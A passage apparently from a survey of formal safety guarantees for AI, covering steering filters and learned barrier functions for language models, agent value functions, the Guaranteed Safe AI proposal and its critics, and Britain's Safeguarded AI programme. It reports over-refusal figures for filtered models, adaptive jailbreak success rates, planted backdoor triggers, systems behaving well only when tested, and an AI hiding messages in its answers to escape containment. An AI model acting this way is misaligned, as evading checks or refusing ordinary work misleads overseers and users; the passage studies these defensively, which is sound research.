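| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 3.2% | 0.545 → 0.518 |
| Llama2-7b | 9.9% → 4.1% | 0.617 → 0.605 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.5% → 3.4% | 0.551 → 0.542 |
| Falcon-7B | 3.9% → 3.0% | 0.421 → 0.423 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.9% → 1.7% | 0.403 → 0.404 |

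Karnik and Bansal also report that steering made 85 per cent of Qwen2-1.5B's offensive replies inoffensive, which by itself would have brought the overall rate of offensive replies below 2 per cent. The measured rate was 3.2 per cent, so steering probably made some inoffensive replies offensive.

When the exact value function is zero or less, a harmful completion is inevitable. The study states this about its own value function, which is a trained network that nobody verified for any set of states. Detection results were similar on two datasets left out of the training, which is evidence about new prompts of those kinds but does not bound the failure rate.

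Using the reduced state reintroduces some of the model error that knowing the exact computation had removed. The next token's activations depend on the whole cache as well as on the latest token's activations at one layer. Two texts could therefore have the same reduced state but continue differently, like the two carts that a latent filter could not distinguish.

The filter also searches where the learned values are least reliable. For Qwen2-1.5B, the radius R was 100, although the longest activation vector in the data had a length of 80. Picking the highest learned value among such distant points favours overestimates. For Llama2-7b, the radius was small relative to the activations, and one steered reply included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

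Errors in the tweet classifier cannot show up in these results, because the same classifier defines failure, trains the value function and scores the replies. One of the study's examples of unsafe text is a grammatical explanation of a swear word, which steering replaced with a lecture on profanity. Dangerous advice in polite language could pass as safe. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that misinformation and encouragement of self-harm need other classifiers.

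### Learned barriers and stronger tests

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, learn barrier functions on the same layer from replies labelled safe or unsafe. Every token in an unsafe reply counts as unsafe, including the harmless ones. The method can combine several barriers, for example one for each category of harm, into

B = −(1/κ) · ln( e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K) ),

where κ is a positive constant. B is never larger than the smallest barrier, so B ≥ 0 means that all of them are satisfied. When B is negative, the filter makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies

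∇B · u + αB ≥ 0,

where u is the movement of the activations from one token to the next. A formula gives the answer directly, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token. SAP takes 191 milliseconds with its usual search.

The researchers tested requests for 80 harmful behaviours and used an adaptive attack designed to work against defended models. Neither the behaviours nor the attack was included in training. All figures in the table are percentages, before and after adding the filter.

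| Model | Attacks that succeed, familiar methods | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

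The barriers generalised well to new topics but much less reliably to a new method of attack. On Gemma-2-9B, no familiar attack succeeded, but more than half of the adaptive ones did. Even for familiar attacks, zero failures across 80 behaviours is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 4 per cent on new behaviours of the same kind.

With a stronger setting (α = 1 instead of 0.01), the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen2-1.5B fell to 3 per cent, but the model refused 77 per cent of harmless requests and solved only 7 per cent of the maths problems.

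Under the accompanying theorem, activations inside the learned safe set stay there, and activations outside it return exponentially. The theorem assumes that the filter directly sets how the activations change, but in a real model the network computes the next token's activations.

The guaranteed return to the safe set is also slow. The condition allows a violation to shrink by as little as a fraction α per token, so with α = 0.01 it could take 69 tokens to halve, and a short reply could end before then. The measured reduction in harm is therefore much larger than what the theorem guarantees. Tran and colleagues make the guarantee conditional on the learned barriers being correct, and say that it does not give a strict worst-case guarantee for the text.

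### Judging actions by their consequences

Text classifiers miss harm that depends on what happens next. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) study language-model agents and define failure by the outcome in a simulator. In one task, an agent must bring a shopping cart under budget before checkout and can remove only a few items.

Suppose the budget is $50, the items cost $30, $25, $20, $12 and $9, and the agent has time to remove two. Removing the two most expensive leaves a total of $41, so the state is safe with a value of $9. An instruction to remove the $9 item first is inoffensive, but following it makes failure certain, because the lowest total the agent can then reach is $57, which gives a value of −$7.

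The filter is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained by reinforcement learning to estimate such values and choose a recovery action. It kept seven of eight carts under budget. Without this training, the same model kept five under budget and GPT-4o kept seven.

A simulated driving task gives better evidence. The car has three state variables, but the filter receives a written description of the scene, encoded as 378,880 numbers (370 × 1,024). The table shows how often each method reached the goal, and how often it failed by hitting something or leaving the road, when it chose every action itself.

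| Method | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true three-variable state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' filter | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on consequences helped, but the learned value function was too optimistic. It classed as safe 44 per cent of the actions from which the filter's own recovery would fail. Nobody verified this function either.

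The failure set in this task is precise because it is defined by distances to obstacles rather than by a judgement about language. But the filter needs a simulator, and the simulator's errors become model error. Pandya and colleagues note that many of the tasks people give to agents still lack reliable simulators. People are especially hard to simulate. When the filter only advised a simulated driver, success rose from 45 to 64 per cent. With a driver who ignored advice unless it sounded urgent, success rose from 26 to 42 per cent. Another language model simulated both drivers, so neither figure measures how a person would respond.

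### A proof for an idealised transformer

One line of work does prove that a barrier is valid. It models a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, as a differential equation in which time stands for depth, so each token's activations change continuously through the layers. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that controlling only the first token is enough to turn any function that meets mild assumptions into a control barrier function.

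The first token influences the last through attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. If a toxicity score depends on the last token, a control applied to the first token cannot immediately change how fast the score rises or falls. It can only change how that rate develops, just as the car's brakes slow its approach to the wall gradually.

The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports that the result holds for almost every choice of the model's weights. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, point out that the exceptional weights can differ from one state to another. Anyone applying the theorem to a particular model still has to check that model's weights across the whole operating region.

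Singh and colleagues strengthen the earlier result by adding a safety margin. Let h be the toxicity limit minus the toxicity score. They prove that h never falls below its starting value or a chosen target, whichever is lower, as long as the state stays in the region where the control works. The proof allows the control to be any size and to update continuously, but it excludes prompts whose score is already rising too fast towards the limit.

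Singh and colleagues simulated a transformer with two tokens and one attention head, whose whole state was two angles. With a limit of 0.5 and a required margin of 0.1, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.08 with the older filter and 0.34 with the new one. No run crossed the limit, but about two of the 150 runs with the new filter violated the margin. They suspect this happened because a computer updates the control in steps. They say their guarantees are "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM", and leave even GPT-2, a model from 2019, to future work.

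The proof also covers the error from approximating the classifier. It requires a smooth classifier, so engineers may need to replace the original with a smooth copy. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.04, a margin of 0.1 on the copy leaves a margin of at least 0.06 on the original. The proof does not cover the difference between the original classifier's scores and what people consider toxic.

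### What exact knowledge of the model is worth

Unlike a physical system's behavior, a language model's computation is known, so one run can show exactly what the model will write for a prompt if it always picks the most probable token and runs on the same hardware with the same arithmetic. The computer can also undo a bad continuation before anyone reads it, whereas a car's motion cannot be undone. *RBCBF*, a later method, goes back to an earlier token and then corrects the token probabilities.

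This does not extend to all prompts, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. In a conversation, each user message also acts as a disturbance, as does each web page or file that a tool returns. None of the filters above has a model that bounds what these inputs may contain. A proof that covers them would have to allow for any text or rely on an assumption about users.

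Size is the other obstacle. For Llama2-7b, Karnik and Bansal's value network has about 68 million parameters and 4,096 inputs, and the language model that supplies the dynamics has another 7 billion parameters. The largest network in the barrier checks by Vertovec and colleagues had about 66,000 parameters and two inputs. Halving a region along each of 4,096 directions produces about 10¹²³³ pieces, so the splitting that worked in four dimensions cannot cover this space.

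Verifiers can handle larger networks when the question is local, such as whether small changes to one input can alter a classification. Much of the formal work on transformers concerns robustness of this kind, and each proof covers only inputs close to the one analysed. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) aims to tighten such analyses by optimising exactly over softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights.

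*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a method for testing a formal property against every path a system can take, to generated text. The number of paths has to be limited, because following ten candidate tokens at each step produces 10²⁰ continuations after 20 tokens, the same as the number of points in the ten-variable grid. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still calls principled methods for verifying language models an urgent need, and looks for them in formal correspondences between restricted kinds of transformer and simpler computing machines.

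## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and its critics

The networks behind today's language models are far too large for a verifier to cover all their possible inputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, instead proposes having a separate program check an AI system's outputs before they can affect the world, without examining the system's internals. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple works, funds a programme along these lines.

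The proposal has three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. In the example of the car and the wall, these correspond to the dynamics, the failure set and the proof. The scheme is meant to apply much more widely, with examples ranging from code translation to household robots and climate stabilisation.

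### The formal definition

The paper's formal definition has four parts:

- A policy π takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.
- A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A safety specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1.
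- A verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and may return a range of values.

A guaranteed safe AI system is a combination of these four for which V(π, m) lies in a permitted set, such as values above 0.999.

The world model returns a set of distributions because people know the odds of some events but not of others. Suppose the car is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Its brakes deliver between 7 and 8 m/s² on a dry road and 6 m/s² on a wet one, and the chance of a wet road is between 1 and 5 per cent. Under full braking the car needs at most 28.6 m to stop on a dry road and 33.3 m on a wet one, so it misses the wall only if the road is dry. If ψ is the probability of missing the wall, the verifier can report a range from 0.95 to 0.99, and the guarantee is the lower figure. The aircraft tables used only probabilities and the reachability recursion used only the worst case, but this definition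 allows a mixture.

An informal version of the definition adds that the specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. It also adds that the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

For Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee can be a proof that failure is impossible, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound with more computing time. The last option is much weaker. Nora Ammann, a co-author, acknowledges in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that such an estimate can be wrong at any given moment because it may have missed whole groups of outcomes. Hofgard's convergence theorem for learned value functions has the same limitation.

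### Why the authors do not rely on testing

Testers can show that a system fails, but without strong assumptions they cannot bound how often it will fail. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A malicious developer could also plant a trigger that is cryptographically hard to find. A system that can detect when it is being tested may behave well only during tests.

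Even simple statistical estimates depend on conditions staying the same. The paper suggests that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. This is optimistic, because a car with that rate would complete a million miles without failure 37 per cent of the time. The upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about three failures per million miles. This bound no longer holds if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, which the authors consider possible.

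Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later helped to cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge engineers still test their materials, so the comparison supports using theory as well as tests. A model-based guarantee requires the world model to be right, though it doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones.

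### Grades of rigour

The paper grades the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
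| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules written by AI in parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
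| 6 | – | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

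*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that strong guarantees need a verifier at Level 8 or above, so its definition also admits systems with lower-level verifiers. A sound barrier certificate or reachability calculation fits the description of Level 9. The sampled bounds of Feng and colleagues are closest to Level 8, although they apply only to a stated distribution of starting states.

A strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model. Latent safety filters for robots use a Level 1 world model, and the cart-pole example showed that a cart can leave its track even when the certificate for its latent model is exactly right.

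The most capable AI systems cannot yet be verified. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda that drew on a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area. It also states that current techniques cannot provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

### A safe set as gatekeeper

One of the proposal's most practical designs, which Ammann calls the black-box simplex architecture, is based on safe sets. It pairs an advanced controller, which nobody has to understand, with a simple baseline controller. At each step, the verifier only has to show that the baseline controller could still recover, not that the advanced controller is safe.

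For the car, the baseline controller is full braking, and the recoverable states are those with v² ≤ 2ad. Suppose the car is d = 45 m from the wall, travelling at v = 20 m/s, with maximum braking of a = 8 m/s², and the advanced controller proposes to coast for a second. Coasting would leave the car 25 m from the wall, which is just enough to stop, so the verifier allows it. If the advanced controller then proposes to coast for another second, that would leave the car 5 m away and unable to stop in time, so the baseline controller takes over.

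Critics object that guarantees may hold only over short periods. Ammann offers this design as part of her answer, because each check covers only the next step or two. But a short check is enough only if someone has already proved that the baseline controller keeps every recoverable state safe from then on. When there are no disturbances, a computer can sometimes test this without storing a grid by simulating the baseline controller from the predicted state, but disturbances require it to compute bounds that contain every possible outcome.

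The design also needs a safe baseline. A car can brake, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off its controller while it is moving would be dangerous. The equivalent of full braking is much less clear for an AI system that negotiates contracts or advises patients.

### A worked example: translating code

One of the paper's more tractable examples is translating programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents some common security flaws. A language model writes the translation. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain types of vulnerability. The world model describes which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do.

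Suppose a C function computes the average of two whole numbers as (a + b)/2, rounded down, using 32-bit integers with a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. In the world model, a and b are always between 0 and one billion. Their sum is at most two billion, which is below the maximum, so the C function and its direct translation always return the same result. This short proof covers about 10¹⁸ pairs of inputs, which would take more than 30 years to test at a billion pairs per second.

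If another program later passes in 1.5 billion twice, the sum no longer fits. The C program's behaviour is then undefined, while the Rust program may stop with an error. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the inputs is false.

The proof also assumes that the computer works as specified. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. In 2023, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a remedy they called provably compliant systems. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, prove from physics that each one meets its specification, and build larger systems whose proofs rely on those of their parts. If someone tampered with the basic components, they would reveal it or erase their secret keys. Suggested uses include AI chips that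 work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, one of the two critics Ammann mainly answers, objects that a proof can cover only a simplified picture of the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. He adds that useful proofs would need detailed and rarely available data about the starting state of the relevant parts of the world.

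Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. Because it predicts only a bound, it may not need complete data about the starting state. Assuming that the car's brakes deliver "at least 6 m/s²" instead of "exactly 8" similarly replaces an exact value with a bound.

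Such a bound has to be true, which measurements alone cannot establish, and tight enough to be useful. Ammann gives the example of a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot whose simulator represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This simplification was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but it is not sound because, as she notes, it has no certified error bound.

The guarantee can allow for some unreliability in the model. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues write, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

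(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million and 15 steps per second, this is 95 per cent after an hour but 27 per cent after a day. A guarantee over a long period therefore needs an extremely reliable model, or frequent checks that the model still fits. Both the paper and Ammann recommend a monitor that compares predictions with observations and switches to a backup controller when they diverge. This works only if the divergence appears while the backup can still prevent a failure.

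DNA synthesis is the most disputed case. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann instead proposes a cautious test that checks whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, that is 30,000 pairs to check. She accepts that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

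The test is easier than simulating a body, but it may not be sound. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that included only proteins would miss them. A sequence that encodes a toxin can also be dangerous without producing a virus.

Omohundro's answer avoids the biology by having the machine make only sequences that a biosafety board had approved. Engineers would prove that nobody could make it produce anything else. This property is much easier to prove, but the board still has to judge which sequences are safe, and researchers can't make a new sequence until the board approves it.

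### Does the framework only move the difficulty?

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular automated software testing tool, and supports formal verification as one method among several.

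Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so outsiders can challenge them. They also argue that a world model can be much simpler than the system it is used to check. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Whether moving the difficulty helps therefore depends on the domain. In chess or code translation, people can write down the rules and check them. In domains that depend on how individual people think and react, an accurate model might be as complex as the AI system itself. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" acknowledges this and suggests listing a range of possible human behaviours, then proving safety for all of them. But if the range includes a person who follows any bad advice, every advice-giving system might fail.

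Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a system needs good predictions about only one harmful plan to carry it out, whereas a guarantee needs a model that covers all plans. The system's own model might also be encoded in its weights in a form that nobody can audit.

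Hatfield-Dodds makes two further objections. The first is that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify, and that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. The verified networks that failed when run on actual computers support his point about arithmetic. However, this objection applies to proofs about the network itself, whereas in the gatekeeper design the AI system supplies an output with a proof that it is safe. Finding the proof may be hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it.

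His second objection concerns proposals to use AI only to write verified software, instead of building systems that act for themselves. Someone can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what action to take next and carrying out the answer. A gatekeeper can check the actions of the systems connected to it, but it cannot stop people from running other systems without one. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them everywhere.

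### Which threats the guarantees would cover

Dickson's other main objection is that proofs will not cover the most serious threats. He argues that if nobody can guarantee that a drone will never hurt anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform, guarantees against losing control of an advanced AI system are even less likely.

Ammann concedes part of this. She writes that the approach suits well-understood domains without chaotic behaviour, such as power grids and supply chains. It is less suitable where results depend on what particular people do, and she does not consider it promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. The approach is meant to contain an AI system that may be too dangerous to deal with directly while still getting useful answers from it, not to give the system good goals.

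Containment has to prevent the system from hiding messages in its answers. Ammann suggests asking only questions whose answers the verifier can prove correct and unique. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The responses to a thousand such questions could still convey a thousand bits, and many useful tasks, such as designing a machine, have no unique answer.

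These restrictions weaken the original case for the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues justify it partly by the dangers of general AI systems, but the most feasible applications are narrow. Ammann answers that narrow applications can reduce general risks. If critical software had no exploitable bugs, for example, neither criminals nor a rogue AI system could use them to attack power or water supplies. She cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a complete formal proof, as evidence that this is possible, though such proofs have so far taken a great deal of skilled labour.

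Both sides expect AI to reduce the work of writing proofs. Ammann mentions a formal mathematics benchmark on which the best success rate rose from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. AI has since improved much further, but Dickson had already accepted that it would help with proofs. He doubted that it would help soon enough with models and specifications, where no automatic checker can confirm that the result matches reality. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models and find gaps in them, while people audit the result. Automating the whole process would expose the models to the AI's own mistakes or deception.

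Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the particular machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication on tamper-resistant hardware, so the guarantee also depends on the security of that hardware.

### What a definition of harm has to contain

The failure set for the car is defined by a single inequality, d < 0. A general assistant would need a specification closer to "do not cause harm", and Dalrymple and colleagues outline one possible formal definition of harm, based on work by Halpern, a coauthor, and others. It starts from a causal model, a set of equations that show how each variable depends on others and what would change if someone intervened. It then assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation a default utility, the level that people would normally expect.

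An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the actual outcome is below the default.
- Some alternative action would have led to an outcome with higher utility.

Suppose a medical system recommends a treatment that leaves the patient at 0.6, when another would have led to 0.9. The recommendation did harm if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5.

The designer therefore makes much of the moral judgement when choosing the default. Suppose a household robot does nothing while someone chokes, although it could have called for help. The robot caused harm if the default is an ordinary healthy evening, but not if the default is what would have happened without a robot in the house. The designer must also decide whose utility counts, how to combine harms to different people, and which alternatives the system should have considered.

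Causation also raises difficulties. Suppose two AI agents cut a hospital's power at the same moment, when either action would have been enough. If either agent alone had done nothing, the power would still have failed, so a simple test of what would have happened otherwise clears both. The authors note that the full definition of causation is more complicated than this test.

Data also may not determine how much harm an action causes. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half the patients given a drug die, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have survived. Both causal models fit the trial exactly, but the drug harms nobody in the first and half the patients in the second. A cautious verifier that allowed for both would have to reject a drug that might be harmless.

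Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and describe several alternatives. Measurable proxies are easier to define, but a powerful optimiser may satisfy a proxy while causing the harm that the proxy was meant to detect. Developers can learn a reward function from human behaviour, but different reward functions often fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. A stricter rule, such as giving the system no incentive to influence the outside world, may be enough for safety but would also prevent much useful work.

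Ammann prefers to specify, for each application, which states the system must reach and which it must avoid, rather than define harm in general. The paper's example of a self-driving car is similar. If the specification requires the car not to hit pedestrians, nobody has to define what it means to recognise one correctly. The specification gap then has to be considered separately for each application.

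### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics argue that verified safety for general AI is mathematically impossible. The theorems they cite are sound, but each applies only to a particular class of programs or verifiers, and the critics often draw broader conclusions.

By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. Safety is an example. For any program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, opens a valve that must stay shut. The new program is safe exactly when P never finishes, so an algorithm that could judge the safety of all programs would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, and many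 programs have such proofs, including the averaging function.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. Their definitions are unusual. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve. In its simplest form, the argument about such a system A runs as follows:

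1. Write a program G that asks A whether G always finishes.
2. If A answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops at once.
3. If A is safe, it cannot answer yes, because that would make the answer false. So G stops.
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

For every safe and trusted system, then, there is at least one problem that a human can solve and the system cannot. A newer system might solve it, but would have a similar problem of its own. The same argument works with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not finish within T steps, but a safe, trusted and deterministic system has to run for almost T steps before it can give that answer.

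This result is compatible with guaranteed safe AI, because a gatekeeper may refuse to approve things that are safe. Panigrahy and Sharan write that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that other definitions of safety and trust may be achievable in practice.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws a stronger conclusion, that nobody can persistently certify a genuinely general AI system as safe. The argument uses Rice's theorem for programs with unlimited inputs and Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem for finite computers. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that safety is decidable for any one fixed finite structure, although the computation can be impractically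 long in the worst case.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular designs. For example, the small-gain argument for agents that influence their neighbours applies to groups of any size, so it is a proof about infinitely many finite systems.

Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can be persistently certified only once it stops changing what it computes. This does not follow, because a particular system may be provably safe even when no algorithm can decide the question for all programs. Suppose that safety means always returning an even number, and that each rewrite turns an output of 0 into 1 and adds 2 to any other output. This rule meets the paper's conditions. But a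 program that always returns 2 will return 4 after one rewrite, 6 after two, and so on. Its output changes with every rewrite but stays even, because adding 2 to a positive even number always gives another one.

Another of the paper's theorems covers verifiers that only observe a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs at each stage. Any such verifier that passes programs with no observed errors will also pass some series of programs that fail on other inputs. The theorem formalises the argument against relying on tests, but it does not apply to verifiers that examine the code, such as one that checks the proof for the averaging function without running the function.

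### Programs built to be checked

Omohundro replies to arguments from undecidability that engineers can design their programs to be verifiable, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. One method is proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof of safety and the computer runs it only if the proof passes a check. The checker only has to confirm that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps, which it can always do in finite time, and doesn't have to decide for itself whether the program is safe.

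Such a checker is sound because it accepts no unsafe program, but incomplete because it rejects every safe program submitted without a valid proof. Barrier certificates are conservative in the same way when they exclude safe states.

Another method restricts programmers to loops with a maximum number of repetitions fixed in advance. Every program then finishes, so the halting problem does not arise. However, a program can no longer search until it finds an answer. It must stop at the limit, even if one more step would have succeeded.

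A similar rule could allow an AI system to rewrite itself only when the new version comes with a proof that it meets the same specification. The system could keep changing indefinitely, but it would have to give up any improvement it could not prove safe. It would also be limited to tasks for which someone has written a specification and a world model, which currently excludes most of what people ask general-purpose assistants to do.

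## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that tries to build guarantees of this kind. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to put provably safe AI controllers in charge of systems such as power grids. ARIA has since cancelled the part that would have developed new machine-learning methods, moved that money into tools for writing and checking proofs, and chosen cybersecurity for the first applications.

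### The 2024 plan

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the plan as the programme's first director. It concerned cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Existing frontier models would do most of the work, in three roles:

1. Together with experts in the field, they would write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. People would audit both.
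2. They would train a controller for the task, in a form that makes it easier to verify than a general-purpose model.
3. They would search for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model, and write it out as a certificate that a simple program could check.

The whole arrangement, called the "gatekeeper", would let the controller act only within the limits that the certificate covers. It would also include a run-time monitor and a backup controller, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends.

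Dalrymple's example of a specification is an upper limit on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. An ordinary barrier certificate can't express this limit, because it rules out failure altogether. A supermartingale certificate can, using a function W of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and has an expected value one step ahead that never exceeds its present value. The probability of ever failing from a state x is then at most W(x), because failing with probability p would make the expected value of W at least p, and that expected value can't rise above W(x).

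Suppose a power station's fuel store gains one unit a day with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, has no upper limit, and fails when it is empty. Take W(x) = (2/3)ˣ, where x is the number of units in store. W is 1 when the store is empty, and its expected value the next day is

0.6·(2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4·(2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ,

the same as today. From ten units, the chance of ever running out is therefore at most 1.7 per cent. One line of algebra covers every future day. But if the store really gains a unit with probability 0.55, the chance is 13 per cent, and at 0.5 the store is certain to run out eventually.

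The programme's first demonstrations were meant to address problems that scientists already understood and could measure, and whose outcomes were not too sensitive to starting conditions. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

The plan also had a political purpose. Using a simple game-theoretic model, Dalrymple argued that competing developers might agree to use superhuman AI only behind such safeguards if the safeguards were ready within about 15 years and yielded more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. A successful demonstration was supposed to persuade people that both conditions could be met.

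### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had planned to give one organisation £18 million to carry out all the machine-learning research, with applications due by October 2025, but it stopped the selection. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, which ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. Many of the abilities the money was meant to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

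Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then succeeded Dalrymple as director and wrote the second thesis, dated May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she confirms that the £18 million went to tools and adds that the programme changed partly because international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely in the time available. The programme would instead concentrate on making society more resilient to powerful AI.

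ARIA also dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications. On its *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that AI with dangerous uses would not become openly available. Events had since ruled that out, and cybersecurity had become the most urgent need. Dalrymple had also said that results come faster in information technology than in physical industries.

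The difficulty of computing safe sets is not among these reasons. Physical systems remain on the list of later applications, and ARIA's *Funded projects* includes active work on supermartingale certificates and on certifying AI agents. But the change postpones some of the hardest problems. A program's source code already describes exactly what the program should do at each step, whereas a model of a power grid has to come partly from measurements.

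### A large search and a small checker

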